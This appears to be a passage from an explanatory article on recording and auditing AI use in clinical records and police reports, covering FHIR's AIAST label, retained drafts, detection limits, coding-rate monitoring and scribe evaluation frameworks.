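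Draft One also shows how a tool can affect coded entries. Unless a department changes the settings, it won't write reports about felonies or arrests, so an officer who wants a draft has a reason to enter a less serious charge. Axon's log lets supervisors see when the software has blocked an officer who then changed the entry and tried again. An AI scribe that worked only for certain kinds of visit could likewise give clinicians a reason to enter a different visit type, and a similar log would show when they did.

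Few other states have followed California. Utah also passed a law in 2025, which requires a disclaimer and an accuracy check, according to EFF, but California went further by requiring departments to keep the draft. It isn't clear how many Californian departments have turned on draft retention. The software is still spreading. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) described departments in Michigan considering it in October.

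### A label for AI in health records

Health care has no equivalent product to argue over, but it does have a draft technical standard. The FHIR exchange format divides a record into units called resources, such as one diagnosis or one test report. A separate Provenance resource can describe where any of them came from. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide from the organisation that maintains the format, adds a simple label for any resource that AI has influenced. The label is the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". In simplified form, the invented patient's diagnosis would look like this:

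```
resource type:   Condition
security label:  AIAST
code:            44054006 (type 2 diabetes mellitus)
```

The label is always in the same place, so a researcher's program could find it without knowing anything else about the resource. Software can also label one element within a resource, such as the coded conclusion of a report that a person wrote the rest of.

HL7 describes a version of the Provenance resource for AI that records which model was used, what information it received and what it produced. The guide also allows for a record of human review. It always requires the label but not the Provenance resource, so a researcher could learn that AI had influenced a diagnosis without learning which model was involved or whether a doctor had checked it.

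The scope of "influenced" is also unclear. Suppose a GP reads an AI-drafted note and then picks the diabetes code by hand. If that code is labelled, nearly every code in a practice with a scribe may be labelled too, and the label will show little more than that the practice has a scribe. If it isn't, researchers will miss any effect the draft had on the GP's choice. Under either rule, a symptom that nobody coded has no resource to label, so the consultation itself also needs a flag.

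When a GP pastes text from a stand-alone scribe, the record system receives it as ordinary text from the GP's account and has no basis for labelling it as AI-written. Labelling can work only if the scribe is integrated with the record system or the GP declares its use.

The guide isn't finished. HL7 put a version to a ballot in January 2026, and in July it still described the online text as a working version and "not an authorized publication". There appear to be no figures on how many record systems apply the label, and it is safest to assume that very few do.

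### Why not detect it afterwards?

Users of unlabelled records can't tell from style whether AI assigned a code, because codes have no style. Style could help identify AI-written notes to some extent, but researchers often don't have the notes, and clinicians' edits make AI's writing harder to distinguish from their own.

Even a fairly good detector would distort a study of coding. If AI drafted 200 of 1,000 notes, and a detector caught 90% of these but also wrongly flagged 5% of the typed ones, it would flag 220 notes, including 40 typed ones, and miss 20 AI drafts. If true coding completeness were 80% for typed notes and 64% for AI drafts, the researcher would find about 80% for unflagged notes and 67% for flagged ones. The estimated difference would be 13 percentage points instead of 16.

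These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the detector makes mistakes at random, which it probably wouldn't. It is more likely to miss notes that a clinician has rewritten thoroughly, and such clinicians may also be more careful about adding codes. The notes it flagged would then come disproportionately from clinicians who edit little, which would make scribes look worse than they are. A new software version could also change the style of the notes and make the detector less accurate.

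The evidence from police reports is similar. Palm Beach police found their AI reports through a written disclosure, but Lafayette police had no such disclosure and couldn't list theirs. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have refused to accept any report written with AI, but they depend on officers to tell them when AI was used.

Users can sometimes delete disclosures too. According to Axon's manual, officers can remove the automatic header or footer that identifies a Draft One report, although the log will still record that they used the software. A log that users can't edit is therefore better evidence of AI use than a sentence in the text.

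### Which safeguards are worth the cost?

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and a flag for each consultation | Changes to record systems and scribes | Comparisons of records with and without AI | Whether an entry is correct |
| Retained drafts | Privacy and legal risk | Audits, and research on what clinicians correct | Anything the scribe never heard |
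| Protected human-written samples | Clinicians' time | Model training, and a baseline for coding | Errors in any particular record |
| Monitoring of coding rates | An analyst's time | Disease statistics | Which entries are wrong |

The best first step is probably to flag each consultation in which a clinician used an AI scribe. An integrated scribe already has this information, so storing it, along with the software version, should take little work. The other safeguards are much less useful without the flag.

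Saving storage is a weak reason to delete drafts, since a million 500-word drafts would fit in about three gigabytes. The greater burdens are protecting the drafts, deciding when to delete them and handing them over in lawsuits. Axon was candid about this in its remark about disclosure headaches. A hospital that found these burdens too heavy could keep the drafts from a random 1% of consultations. Researchers could still estimate how often clinicians correct the scribe, but an auditor would rarely find the draft for a disputed bill.

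Axon uses language models to summarise officers' edits to drafts and remove personal details, and it keeps the resulting insights indefinitely (Axon, 2025). A department that doesn't keep drafts may therefore know less about how its officers edit than Axon, its supplier, does.

Hospitals' archives from before AI scribes are already a protected sample of human-written notes. They cost nothing beyond storage, but they won't include new diseases, treatments or ways of coding. To keep the sample current, clinicians would have to keep typing some notes. If they typed the notes for one consultation in 20, chosen at random, they would give up about 48 seconds of the 16 minutes that Rotenstein and colleagues found a scribe saves per eight hours of patient care. The typed consultations would also provide a comparison group for coding. Nobody appears to have tried this as a permanent arrangement, and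 doctors might resent it or lose the habit of typing good notes.

Monitoring coding rates doesn't require access to the notes, and it is how the Wisconsin team caught its faulty template. But a single practice usually has too few consultations for this to work. Suppose the GPs at one practice code fatigue in 40 consultations a month. Chance alone would make the count vary between about 28 and 52, so a fall of a fifth, to 32, would look like normal variation. Across 25 such practices, the same fall would take the count from 1,000 to 800, well below the roughly 940 that chance could explain. Regional health bodies or record suppliers are therefore better placed to monitor coding rates, and they should track individual codes as well as the total.

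Small organisations are also the least likely to change default settings. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, about three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few IT staff. Small medical practices are in a similar position. If vendors leave a safeguard off by default, it will probably stay off in many of these organisations.

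### Do scribe evaluations measure codes?

Hospitals are more likely to monitor codes if standard evaluations of scribes include them, but so far these evaluations barely do. CHAI's framework lists nearly 30 measures, from clinicians' burnout to differences in speech recognition between accents, but none counts coded diagnoses. The closest is the share of medical terms in the transcript that the AI system captures, with a suggested local target of at least 90%. A scribe could reach that target while writing every diagnosis as free text with no codes.

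The framework measures billing as a benefit, using the 5.8% rise in billed work that Holmgren and colleagues found in San Francisco as a benchmark for financial productivity. CHAI describes its benchmarks as reference points, not pass marks, and asks hospitals to report note quality alongside financial productivity. Even so, a hospital that followed the framework would not notice if its doctors coded depression less often.

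*A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, 2026) lists "coding acuity", meaning how severe or complex the codes are, among the measures of how an AI scribe performs in a health system. It suggests that organisations track changes in coding patterns, and calls version tracking essential because vendors update their models and instructions so often. But it doesn't propose a measure of completeness, and tracking patterns alone wouldn't show whether a change made the codes more accurate. One of the paper's contributors works for Suki, which sells an AI scribe.

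Biro argues that health organisations have to do this work themselves because vendors can't see enough of the organisations' data, but concedes that most American organisations lack the means to test scribes and will depend on results from vendors and academic centres. Counting codes is one of the easier tests to run locally, since American hospitals already collect diagnosis codes for billing.
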